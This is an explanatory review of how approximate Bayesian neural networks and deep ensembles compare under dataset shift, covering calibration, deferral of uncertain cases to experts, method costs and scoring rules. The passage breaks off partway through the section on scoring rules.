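# Comparing approximate Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles under dataset shift

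## What the comparisons ask of a model

A neural network that classifies images outputs a probability for each class, say 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". These probabilities are its predictive distribution, and the largest is its confidence. Confidence often stays high on inputs unlike anything in the training data, even though the network makes many more mistakes on them. Two families of methods aim to correct this. Approximate Bayesian neural networks replace the single setting of a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with a probability distribution over many settings. Deep ensembles average the predictions of several separately trained networks. Since 2019, researchers have run the same tests on both families under dataset shift, which is any difference between a model's training data and its test data.

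### Handing over the uncertain cases

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner et al., 2022) describes a medical screening pipeline for an eye disease that can lead to blindness. A model produces a diagnosis and an uncertainty estimate for each retina scan. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the diagnosis goes through without review. Otherwise the scan goes to a medical expert. This only helps if most of the scans the model would get wrong are sent to the expert.

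*GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast decision model, sets out the usual rule for such a system, which is to automate the answer when confidence is at or above a threshold and defer otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers on its own, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. The threshold has a stable meaning only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of its predictions that are right. For example, 80% of the predictions a calibrated model makes with confidence 0.8 are correct. A threshold of 0.9 on such a model keeps the error rate among automated answers at or below 10%, but this limit is not guaranteed if the model is poorly calibrated.

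A clinic could instead fix the referral rate and send the most uncertain 20% of scans to the expert. This requires less of the model, because the exact confidence values don't matter as long as wrong answers get lower values than right ones.

Calibration alone is also not enough. Sight-threatening disease appears in just under 20% of the American scans that Band and colleagues use. A model that ignored the image and gave every scan a 0.2 probability of disease would be almost perfectly calibrated, but useless for identifying which scans show disease.

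Under shift, both the values and the ordering can go wrong. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, to sort photographs into 25 broad categories. They then tested it on subtypes that were missing from the training set but belonged to the same categories, as an unfamiliar breed of dog is still a dog. Accuracy fell from 91.0% to 60.7%, while average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. The network's probabilities implied about 18 wrong answers in 100, but about 39 were wrong.

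Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether deferral still helps on satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud. They attached a simple classifier to each of 16 pretrained encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of features). Average accuracy fell from 0.84 on clear images to 0.34 at the third of five severity levels and 0.15 at the fifth. The benefit of discarding the least confident 10% of predictions shrank towards zero as severity rose. This is partly arithmetic, because when only 15% of answers are right, discarding a tenth of them can raise accuracy to about 17% at most. Someone relying on deferral would still have a problem, since the system would have to hand over nearly everything and its confidence doesn't indicate this.

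### Averaging over several networks

The literature distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's limited knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) introduces the distinction. Two experts may assign different sleep stages to the same few seconds of a brain recording, and this uncertainty is aleatoric because collecting more recordings of the same type will not make those seconds less ambiguous. A model's uncertainty about a scan from a type of camera absent from its training set is epistemic because more data could reduce it.

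The line between epistemic (reducible) and aleatoric (irreducible) uncertainty is not entirely firm. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) notes that whether uncertainty counts as reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, add that the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model class and the input features. For example, adding a second sensor may make some of the apparent noise predictable. For dataset shift, epistemic uncertainty is usually the one of interest, because the training data contain little information about the new inputs.

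Bayesian statistics offers a direct way to represent it. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well. One starts from a prior $p(w)$, a probability distribution over weight settings $w$ chosen before seeing any data. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data $D$ to give the posterior, $p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$, which favours settings that fit the data and were plausible to begin with. To predict the label $y$ of a new input $x$, one averages the predictions of all the settings, weighted by the posterior:

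$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s)$$

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of realistic size, so both families approximate it by averaging over a finite number $S$ of weight settings, which is called model averaging. Approximate Bayesian methods draw these settings from an approximation to the posterior that takes less computation, and a deep ensemble gets them from separate training runs. The sum on the right has the same form either way, so comparing the two families is largely a matter of comparing the weight settings they use.

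In an invented example of averaging, three networks classify a clear photograph of a cat, with "cat" and "dog" as the only classes. They give "cat" probabilities of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, which average to 0.98. When the photograph is corrupted, the same networks give "cat" 0.95, 0.40 and 0.15. The average is now 0.50, the most uncertain result possible with two classes. Suppose the system defers to a person whenever the higher of the two class probabilities is below 0.8. If it used only the third network, it would accept the wrong answer, "dog", with confidence 0.85. With the average, it sends the photograph to a person. However, it would also have accepted the first network's correct answer, which had confidence 0.95, and averaging loses that answer.

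Band and colleagues use a standard formula to split total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The formula uses entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. For two classes, 0 bits means certainty and 1 bit means an even split. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction. The average of their separate entropies estimates the aleatoric part, and the remainder, which comes from disagreement between the networks, estimates the epistemic part. For the corrupted cat, the total is 1 bit, of which about 0.62 comes from the networks' individual uncertainty and 0.38 from their disagreement. For the clear photograph, the total is 0.14 bits, of which disagreement contributes less than 0.01.

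Averaging doesn't help if the networks all make the same mistake. If each had given "cat" a probability of 0.10, the average would also be 0.10, and the ensemble would be as confidently wrong as its members. The benefit of averaging therefore depends on the networks agreeing on familiar inputs and disagreeing on unfamiliar ones.

There is decent evidence that separately trained networks behave this way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies were almost equally accurate (75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points). On ObjectNet, which shows some of the same kinds of object in unusual settings, two copies gave different answers for 51% of images on average, compared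 with 25% for ImageNet photographs from the classes the two collections share. The training data had not determined how the networks would classify the stranger pictures, so their answers depended on the random seed. Disagreement of this size does not guarantee good calibration, though. Average accuracy on ObjectNet was only 26%, so well-calibrated predictions would have to be very uncertain.

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed a simpler alternative to Bayesian networks, which needed substantial changes to training and extra computation. A deep ensemble trains several ordinary networks (five by default) from different random starts and averages their probabilities with equal weight. The paper mainly compared it with MC dropout, an approximate Bayesian method that averages several passes through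 one network while randomly switching off some of its units. In one test, the models were trained on handwritten digits and then shown letters. The ensemble's uncertainty on the letters grew as members were added, while MC dropout still made some predictions with near-total confidence. The results were surprising at a time when most work on uncertainty in deep learning was Bayesian, but the tests of shift relied on classes absent from training and did not show how calibration changes as familiar inputs gradually degrade.

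### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

Later comparisons use a wider range of test inputs, and the kind of input determines what an experimenter can measure.

Artificially corrupted inputs are ordinary test examples that have been deliberately damaged, for instance by blurring a photograph. The experimenter chooses how severe the damage is. Lehmann and colleagues imitate the smear from a moving satellite by averaging neighbouring pixels along a line, over 3 pixels at the mildest of five levels and 21 at the strongest. Blurring a photograph of a ship doesn't change its correct label, so this is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct answer for a given input does not. This description holds only while the correct answer can still be recovered from the input. At its strongest level, simulated cloud covers the whole image, and it is not obvious that any classifier could do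 well.

Naturally shifted inputs come from a real change of circumstances, such as a new hospital or laboratory. Band and colleagues train on retina scans from the United States and test on scans from India, which come from different patients and different equipment and are noisier. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) trains sleep-scoring models on ordinary laboratory mice and tests them on five other groups, including mice with narcolepsy and rats from another laboratory. Researchers don't control how severe these shifts are, and the species, the recording equipment and even the conventions for labelling sleep stages can change together. If the conventions change, the same recording may get a different label, and the shift is no longer purely covariate. Natural shifts are therefore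 more realistic than corruptions, but it is harder to tell why a method does badly on them.

Unseen-class inputs belong to none of the training classes. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) gave photographs of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The networks can only predict one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so every prediction is wrong.

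For corrupted and naturally shifted inputs, the correct class is still one of the model's options, so an experimenter can measure accuracy and check calibration by comparing accuracy with the stated confidence. House numbers belong to none of the ten classes, so every method has zero accuracy. Confidence can't go below 0.1 with ten classes, so even a network that gave them all equal probability would look overconfident. Experimenters can therefore only test detection, which means checking whether uncertainty is enough higher on house numbers than on familiar pictures for a threshold to separate the two. Good detection is useful, but it does not show that predictions made with 0.7 confidence on blurred pictures are correct 70% of the time.

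Some inputs fall between these categories. The unfamiliar subtypes in the experiment of Su and colleagues have a valid label, as under covariate shift, yet what changes is the content of the picture and not its quality. The difference matters for confidence. Su and colleagues corrupted photographs of familiar subtypes just enough to cost the ResNet-50 as much accuracy as the new subtypes did. Averaged over four datasets, the corruption lowered confidence by 17.3 percentage points and the new subtypes by only 9.9. So success on blurred images is weak evidence of success on new content. (These were single networks. The experiment does not show whether model averaging would narrow the gap.)

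### The form of the experiment

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison under shift in 2019, and most later ones follow a similar design. Researchers train every method on the same data and tune it on held-out examples from the same distribution. They then freeze the models, test them on clean test examples and on increasingly corrupted versions of them, and plot accuracy and calibration against severity, with one curve for each method. For photographs, Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types of corruption at five intensities each. They also applied the design to a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, where they replaced input categories with random ones and used the probability of replacement as the severity.

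Freezing matters because it matches the situation of a deployed model. Someone with plenty of labelled examples from the new hospital could measure the gap between confidence and accuracy there and correct it. The problem is harder before those labels exist. Lehmann and colleagues apply the rule to temperature scaling, which divides a model's outputs by one constant to correct its confidence. They choose the constant on 400 clean images and never adjust it afterwards.

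Accuracy normally falls for every method as the shift gets more severe, and nobody expects model averaging to prevent that. Ideally, according to Ovadia and colleagues, predictions become more uncertain as accuracy drops, so that calibration stays roughly constant. The methods are therefore compared by how much their calibration changes as the shift gets more severe. In 2019, ensembles did best on most measures.

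A severity level on these curves is not a fixed physical quantity. Lehmann and colleagues tune the opacity of their clouds separately for each dataset, so "level 3" on one dataset need not match "level 3" on another. Natural shifts usually produce a few separate points instead of a curve, and those points can be based on little data. In the sleep study, three of the five shifted groups contain only four to six recordings, each a day long.

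Calibration is an average over a particular distribution of inputs, so good calibration on familiar data places almost no constraint on calibration elsewhere. Comparing models only on familiar data would take much less work, but it would not show which is better calibrated under shift. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten retina classifiers that differed only in the random seed of the last stage of training, and plotted confidence against accuracy for two of them. On the four camera types in the training data, the two curves were nearly identical, so a calibration test on those cameras could not have told the models apart. On a fifth type, absent from training, the curves differed markedly.

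The same thing happens between different models. Lehmann and colleagues compared encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery with encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs, using two datasets where all the encoders received identical colour images. On clean images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.023 for the satellite and aerial encoders and 0.024 for the photograph encoders. At the third level of cloud, the gaps were 0.44 and 0.25 respectively. Across all four of their classification datasets, the ranking of the 16 encoders by calibration on clean images had almost no relation to their ranking at the third level of cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). That figure is imprecise with only 16 encoders, but the relation weakened with severity under all three types of corruption they tried.

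## The methods compared and what each costs

Each method in these comparisons supplies the weight settings $w_1, \dots, w_S$ whose predictions are averaged. We can describe a method by the distribution $q(w)$ that its settings come from, which takes the place of the true posterior $p(w \mid D)$. For some methods $q$ is a single point, for others it is spread around one point, and for ensembles it is a handful of separate points. How a method arrives at $q$ largely determines how much compute training takes, and the number of settings it uses largely determines how much compute prediction takes.

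### A single setting of the weights

Training usually means stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which reduces a loss by adjusting the weights in many small steps, each computed from a small batch of examples. For classification, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, summed over the training examples, plus a penalty on large weights. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, point out that this loss already has a Bayesian reading. The sum over examples is $-\log p(D \mid w)$, and the penalty is $-\log p(w)$ for a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Ordinary training therefore looks for a peak of the posterior:

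$$w_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\min_w \left[ -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w) \right]$$

Many papers label a single network "MAP", short for "maximum a posteriori" (others write "vanilla"). Its distribution over the weights is $q(w) = \delta(w - w_{\text{MAP}})$, where $\delta$ puts all the probability on one point. Prediction takes one pass through the network, and researchers tune only the usual settings, such as the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and the strength of the penalty. The single network serves as the baseline because it has only one setting of the weights, so there are no predictions from other settings to compare.

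Temperature scaling keeps the same weights and changes only the last step of prediction. A classifier first computes a raw score $z_c$ for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides them all by a constant $T$ before the conversion:

$$p(y = c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_c / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

After training, the experimenter picks the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on validation data. If there are two classes and their logits differ by 3, the network's confidence is 0.95 with $T = 1$ and 0.82 with $T = 2$. $T$ doesn't affect the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. The method is meant to correct confidence on data like the validation set. Since $T$ is the same for every input, the correction carries over to shifted data only if the network is overconfident there to about the same degree.

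### Distributions around one solution

The benefit of averaging predictions depends on disagreement between them on unfamiliar inputs. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) expect this disagreement from weight settings that all fit the training data. Four methods look for such settings near one trained network.

**MC dropout.** Dropout is a training technique that switches off each unit with probability $p$ at every step, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one unit. Engineers normally turn it off for prediction. MC dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network $S$ times and averages the results. If $W$ is the weight matrix of one layer, pass $s$ uses

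$$W^{(s)} = W \,\mathrm{diag}(b^{(s)}), \qquad b^{(s)}_j \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1-p)$$

up to a constant that compensates for the missing units. Each $b_j$ is 1 or 0 at random, and a zero removes all the weights leaving unit $j$. So $q$ is a collection of thinned copies of one network.

Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed MC dropout in 2016 as a form of approximate Bayesian inference. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted that interpretation. A posterior has to depend on the training data and should narrow as data accumulate, but a dropout rate fixed by hand produces the same relative noise after a thousand examples as after a million. They found it more natural to see MC dropout as an ensemble whose members share their weights. On either interpretation, the hope is that the thinned copies of the network will disagree more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

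The main choices are the dropout rate, the layers that get dropout and the number of passes. For CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues applied dropout before every layer except the raw input, tuned the rate and averaged 128 passes. They also tested a last-layer version, with dropout only before the final layer. This version needs much less compute because the rest of the network runs once per input, but all its passes share the same features.

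**Mean-field variational inference.** This method learns a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for every weight, so that

$$q(w) = \prod_i \mathcal{N}(w_i \mid \mu_i, \sigma_i^2)$$

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = -\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\left[\log p(D \mid w)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left[q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\right]$$

The left-hand term is the expected log loss over weights drawn from $q$. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much $q$ differs from the prior. At each step the program draws random weights, $w_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i \epsilon_i$ with $\epsilon_i$ from a standard Gaussian, and adjusts both $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The expected loss pushes $\sigma_i$ down if a small change in the weight would damage the fit, while the divergence keeps $\sigma_i$ close to its value under the prior if the data hardly constrain the weight. Advocates expect predictions on unfamiliar inputs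 to depend more on these loosely determined weights, which would make the sampled predictions spread out. To predict, one draws $S$ sets of weights from $q$ and averages their predictions, as with the other sampling methods.

"Mean-field" means that $q$ treats the weights as independent, which can make it understate their uncertainty. Suppose the data determine the sum of two weights very precisely but not their difference. Many pairs of values then fit, as long as one weight rises when the other falls. Independent Gaussians can't represent that relationship, and the objective heavily penalises putting probability on settings that fit badly, so the best $q$ allows each weight only a narrow range. If two weights have a Gaussian posterior with a correlation of −0.99, the optimal mean-field approximation gives each weight only about 14% of its true standard deviation.

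The method is also harder to apply than its formula suggests. To get it working on CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues made only one layer in each block of the network variational, removed batch normalisation (a standard step that rescales the signals inside a network), changed the activation function and carefully tuned the starting values. The "SVI" model in their CIFAR-10 results is therefore only partly variational, and its architecture differs from those of the competing methods. Daxberger and colleagues multiplied the divergence term by 0.1 in their own baseline. This is equivalent to counting every training example ten times, so $q$ is narrower than an approximation to the ordinary posterior would be. The prior, the initial spread and any multiplier on the divergence term all need tuning, or at least a deliberate choice.

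IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) is a newer way to train the same kind of distribution. According to Seligmann and colleagues, it still uses an independent Gaussian for each weight, but it addresses the difficulty of optimisation by using information about the curvature of the loss to choose better steps for the means and variances.

**Last-layer Laplace.** The Laplace approximation starts from a finished network and asks how sharply the loss rises around it. A steep rise means that the data determine the weights well, and a shallow one means that other values would do almost as well. Near a minimum the loss is roughly quadratic. A quadratic loss corresponds to a Gaussian posterior whose covariance is the inverse of the curvature:

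$$q(w) = \mathcal{N}\left(w \mid w_{\text{MAP}},\, H^{-1}\right), \qquad H = -\nabla_w^2 \log p(D, w)\Big|_{w = w_{\text{MAP}}}$$

$H$, the Hessian, has one row and one column for each weight. For a network with 25 million weights it would have 625 trillion entries. The last-layer version avoids this by fixing all the earlier layers at their trained values and applying the formula only to the weights $w^{L}$ of the final layer:

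$$q(w) = \delta\left(w^{-L} - w^{-L}_{\text{MAP}}\right)\, \mathcal{N}\left(w^{L} \mid w^{L}_{\text{MAP}},\, (H^{L})^{-1}\right)$$

Here $w^{-L}$ stands for all the other weights. Even the last-layer matrix can be too large, so the software of Daxberger and colleagues replaces it by default with a product of two much smaller matrices, an approximation called KFAC.

Prediction needs no repeated passes. The final layer is linear, so a Gaussian over its weights gives a Gaussian over the logits. With two classes, if the logit has mean $z$ and variance $v(x)$, a standard approximation gives

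$$p(y = 1 \mid x) \approx \sigma\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v(x)/8}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function, which turns a logit into a probability. With $z = 3$, confidence is 0.95 when the variance is zero and 0.81 when it is 8, which is nearly the same reduction as a temperature of 2 produced above. The advantage over temperature scaling is that the divisor depends on the input. If an input produces a combination of features that was rare in training, the data say little about the weights that handle it, $v(x)$ is large and confidence drops. However, the earlier layers are fixed. If they turn a strange image into familiar-looking features, the approximation has no way to register that the image was strange.

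The main quantity to tune is the variance of the prior, which matters because it sets the spread of the weights in directions that the training data don't constrain. Daxberger and colleagues describe three ways to choose it. The first maximises the log-likelihood on validation data. The second maximises an estimate of how probable the training data are under the model as a whole, and needs no validation set. The third adds a reward for high uncertainty on a set of out-of-distribution inputs. Readers of a comparison should check whether it used the third, because the method is then tuned on out-of-distribution data that the other methods may not have had.

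**SWAG.** Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, proposed a Gaussian that comes from the path of training itself. After a normal training run, SGD continues with a constant and fairly high learning rate, so the weights keep moving around a good region without settling. The program records the weights at regular intervals, typically once per epoch (one pass through the training data). With $T$ such snapshots, SWAG computes their mean and the variance of each weight separately:

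$$\bar{w} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{diag}} = \mathrm{diag}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t^2 - \bar{w}^2\right)$$

The squares apply to each weight separately. To capture the way weights move together, SWAG also keeps the last $K$ snapshots, each as a deviation from the running mean. If these deviations are the columns of a matrix $A$, the distribution is

$$q(w) = \mathcal{N}\left(\bar{w},\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \tfrac{1}{K-1} A A^{\top}\right)\right)$$

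The second part of the covariance is "low-rank", because it allows joint movement in at most $K$ directions out of millions. The factor of one half is there because both parts include the variance of the weights. Drawing a new setting is simple, with $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ as vectors of standard Gaussian noise:

$$w = \bar{w} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}\,\epsilon_1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,A\,\epsilon_2$$

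Maddox and colleagues usually averaged 30 such draws. If the network uses batch normalisation, each draw also needs new normalisation statistics, because the stored ones were computed for different weights. On ImageNet, they recomputed these statistics for every draw, using a random 10% of the training data. Some comparisons also include SWA, which is a single network with the mean weights $\bar{w}$.

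The learning rate of the collection phase needs the most care, since it affects how far the weights move and hence how wide $q$ is. Maddox and colleagues found that deep networks violate the assumptions of a theory under which SGD with the right constant rate samples from the true posterior. The rate the theory recommended was about ten times too large to use, and the loss at the end of training still curved downwards in some directions, so the network was not at a true minimum. In practice, the rate is chosen using validation data. Maddox and colleagues also expected SWAG to underestimate the variance in directions that the training path hardly explores, but still to spread its probabilities widely on images from classes absent from training, and much less on familiar images.

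### Averaging over separate solutions

A deep ensemble takes its weight settings from $M$ complete training runs:

$$q(w) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \delta\left(w - w^{(m)}_{\text{MAP}}\right)$$

Each member starts from different random weights and is trained on the examples in a different order. Older ensemble methods often also train each member on a random resample of the data, to make the members more different. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues advised against this for neural networks, because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, which makes each member worse. The settings that work for a single network also work for every member, so the number of members is almost the only new thing to tune.

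Lakshminarayanan and colleagues contrasted deep ensembles with Bayesian averaging, which assumes that one of the available models is true and gives that model increasing weight as data accumulate. An ensemble keeps combining its members however much data there is, which may be better when none of them is true. They added that even exact Bayesian averaging has no guarantee under shift. Later papers, including one by Seligmann and colleagues, count the ensemble as a rough approximation to the posterior because it also has the form of a $q(w)$, though this classification does not change its predictions.

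The more useful distinction is whether a method covers one basin or several, where a basin is one of the many separate regions of good solutions in a neural network's loss. MC dropout, mean-field variational inference, last-layer Laplace and SWAG each model the shape of a single basin in a different way, so every set of weights they draw is a variation on the same trained network. The members of a deep ensemble normally end up in different basins, but the ensemble has only one point in each and no information about the shape around it.

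Using several basins may help partly because separate runs can learn different features. The runs may then rely on different cues that work equally well on the training data, and an unfamiliar image may have only some of those cues. Variations on one network are less likely to differ in their features, and in last-layer methods they all share the same features.

However, distance between weights is a poor guide to distance between predictions. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections moves a network to a different point in weight space without changing its predictions, so two networks in different basins need not disagree. Daxberger and colleagues argue that staying in one basin may be less limiting than it seems, because outputs depend on weights in a highly nonlinear way. Basins also lack sharp borders, and Maddox and colleagues cite work showing that paths of low loss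 can connect separate solutions. Using several basins tends to increase disagreement but doesn't guarantee it, so how much the members of a given ensemble disagree has to be measured.

If one method covers several basins and another describes the shape of one, combining them is an obvious next step. An ensemble of Bayesian networks replaces each point in the deep ensemble with a local distribution:

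$$q(w) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} q_m(w)$$

An ensemble of Bayesian networks is called MultiSWAG when the local method is SWAG, and Seligmann and colleagues call the general pattern "MultiX". In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) test the natural hypothesis that if ensembling and a local Bayesian method each improve on a single network, combining them should do better still. They use SWAG and last-layer Laplace, among other methods. Each of their ensembles of Bayesian networks draws 200 samples in total, so with 20 members each contributes 10. Sørensen and colleagues instead draw 30 samples from each of 10 members, which takes 300 passes per prediction.

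### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference

All of these distributions are approximations, and judging them requires something closer to the true posterior. Researchers use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) for this. HMC treats $-\log p(w \mid D)$ as the height of a landscape. It gives an imaginary ball at the current weights a random push, simulates its motion in many small steps, and then accepts or rejects its final position using a rule that corrects for simulation errors. Repeated long enough, this produces weight settings that follow the posterior exactly, whatever its shape, and it can in principle move between basins.

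Each step of HMC takes much more computation than a step of SGD, because HMC needs the slope for the whole training set, while SGD estimates it from a small batch. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and batches of 128, an HMC step takes about 390 times as much work. Jordahn and colleagues report that in the largest experiment of this kind, which Pavel Izmailov and colleagues published in 2021, some chains (sequences of samples) took more than 60 million epochs to converge on CIFAR-10. That is roughly 300,000 times the 200 epochs for which Ovadia and colleagues trained their ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Even so, other researchers have questioned whether the chains explored the whole posterior.

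HMC is therefore a benchmark rather than a practical method to deploy. Seligmann and colleagues, for example, compare the predictions of methods that need less compute with those from the published HMC samples. A close match shows that an approximation is faithful to the posterior, but not that it works well under shift.

Some related methods need less compute because they use batches. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Sørensen and colleagues include, is ordinary SGD on the same landscape with a calculated amount of Gaussian noise added at each step. It samples from the posterior only in the limit of infinitely small steps, so with the step sizes people use in practice it is also an approximation.

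### The bill for each method

The table below gives each method's resource use as a multiple of a single network's. It combines the figures tabulated by Ovadia and colleagues, the storage rule that Maddox and colleagues give for SWAG, and the measurements of Daxberger and colleagues. $S$ is the number of passes or samples per prediction, $M$ the number of ensemble members and $K$ the rank of SWAG's covariance. The last column gives the storage for a network with 25 million weights, about the size of a ResNet-50, at four bytes per weight, with $M = 10$ and $K = 20$.

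| Method | Training | Prediction | Storage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 GB |
| Temperature scaling | 1, plus a pass over the validation data | 1 | 1 | 0.1 GB |
| MC dropout | about 1 | $S$ | 1 | 0.1 GB |
| Mean-field variational inference | 2 to 5 | $S$ | 2 | 0.2 GB |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1, plus about a pass over the training data | about 1 | slightly over 1 | 0.12 GB |
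| SWAG | 1 to 2 | $S$, plus normalisation updates | $K + 2$ | 2.2 GB |
| Deep ensemble | $M$ | $M$ | $M$ | 1 GB |
| MultiSWAG | $M$ to $2M$ | $M \times S$, plus normalisation updates | $M(K+2)$ | 22 GB |

Ovadia and colleagues list the same multiple for training and prediction with dropout and variational inference. But training normally uses one random draw per step, so for dropout the multiple applies in practice only to prediction. Variational inference takes more computation to train for other reasons, such as slower convergence. Sørensen and colleagues start it from a trained single network and then train for another 1.5 times the original number of passes through the data, or 2.5 times in total.

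The range for SWAG reflects different set-ups. Sørensen and colleagues extend training by about 10% to collect their snapshots. Daxberger and colleagues collect 40 snapshots after 100 epochs and include the normalisation updates. They measured almost double the training time of a single network, and prediction with 30 samples took more than ten times as long. In the same test, last-layer Laplace added almost nothing to training or prediction time. Daxberger and colleagues advocate last-layer Laplace and timed the version that needs no sampling, but they report that sampling the logits would make prediction only about 20% slower.

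For the 25-million-weight network, suppose that training takes a day and one pass takes 5 milliseconds. Ten dropout passes and ten ensemble members both take 50 milliseconds per prediction if they run one after another. The whole difference between them is in training and storage, where the ensemble needs ten machine-days and 1 GB, against about one day and 0.1 GB for dropout. (The ensemble's runs are independent, so ten machines can finish them in a day. Variants such as BatchEnsemble cut the bill by letting members share most of their weights.)

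SWAG of rank 20 takes between one and two days to train but stores 22 vectors the size of the network, more than twice as much as the ensemble. These vectors can stay in ordinary memory, because the graphics processor needs only one sampled network at a time. Drawing a sample takes roughly 500 million multiplications, fewer than a ResNet-50 needs to process one photograph. The slow steps are the 30 passes through the network for each prediction, which take 150 milliseconds, and the normalisation updates. Each sample's update uses 10% of the training data, so 30 samples require the equivalent of three passes through the training set. One can do the updates once and keep the 30 finished networks, but they occupy 3 GB.

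Last-layer Laplace needs far less computation and memory. In a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the final layer connects 2,048 features to 1,000 classes, so it has about 2 million weights. Their full covariance matrix would still take up some 17,000 GB, but the two smaller matrices that replace it have about 5 million entries in total and need 0.02 GB.

The same method can need different amounts of compute and memory in different papers, because the values of $S$, $M$ and $K$ vary. Jordahn and colleagues use SWAG with a rank of 100 for most of their networks, which requires storing 102 vectors instead of 22. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Ovadia and colleagues used 128 passes for dropout and 10 members for the ensemble, so dropout needed almost 13 times as much compute as the ensemble at prediction time.

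## Scoring uncertainty, and why the scores disagree

No single score is enough to compare these methods' predictive distributions, because a stated probability can be good in one respect and poor in another. In an invented test of ten shifted cases with two classes, models B and C each get six cases right. Model B has confidence 0.60 on every case. Model C has confidence 0.95 on five cases and gets all of them right. It has confidence 0.65 on the other five and gets only one right.

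| Score | Best value | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Signed ECE | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| Log loss | 0 | 0.673 | 0.489 |
| AUROC for errors | 1 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Error rate after deferring half the cases | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

Model B has the best results on both calibration scores, and model C has the best results on all the other scores. Ten cases are far too few for a reliable comparison, but the scores can disagree in the same way with ten thousand cases.

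### Scores for the stated probabilities

Log loss, also called negative log-likelihood, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p(y_n \mid x_n)$$

Here $N$ is the number of test cases. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by predicting the true probabilities. Suppose 70% of inputs of a certain kind belong to the first class. Predicting 0.7 for that class gives an expected log loss of 0.611. An overconfident prediction of 0.9 raises it to 0.765, and an underconfident prediction of 0.5 raises it to 0.693.

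The drawback of log loss is that a few cases can dominate the average. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.01, the loss for that case is 4.6, and at 0.0001 it is 9.2. One case with a probability of 0.0001 among 100 adds 0.09 to the average, which could easily exceed the difference between two methods. Ovadia and colleagues list this emphasis on extreme probabilities as the score's main weakness. Log loss also depends on whether someone has adjusted a model's temperature, so a method can score better than its competitors merely because no one adjusted theirs.

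The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\left(p(c \mid x_n) - \mathbb{1}[c = y_n]\right)^2$$

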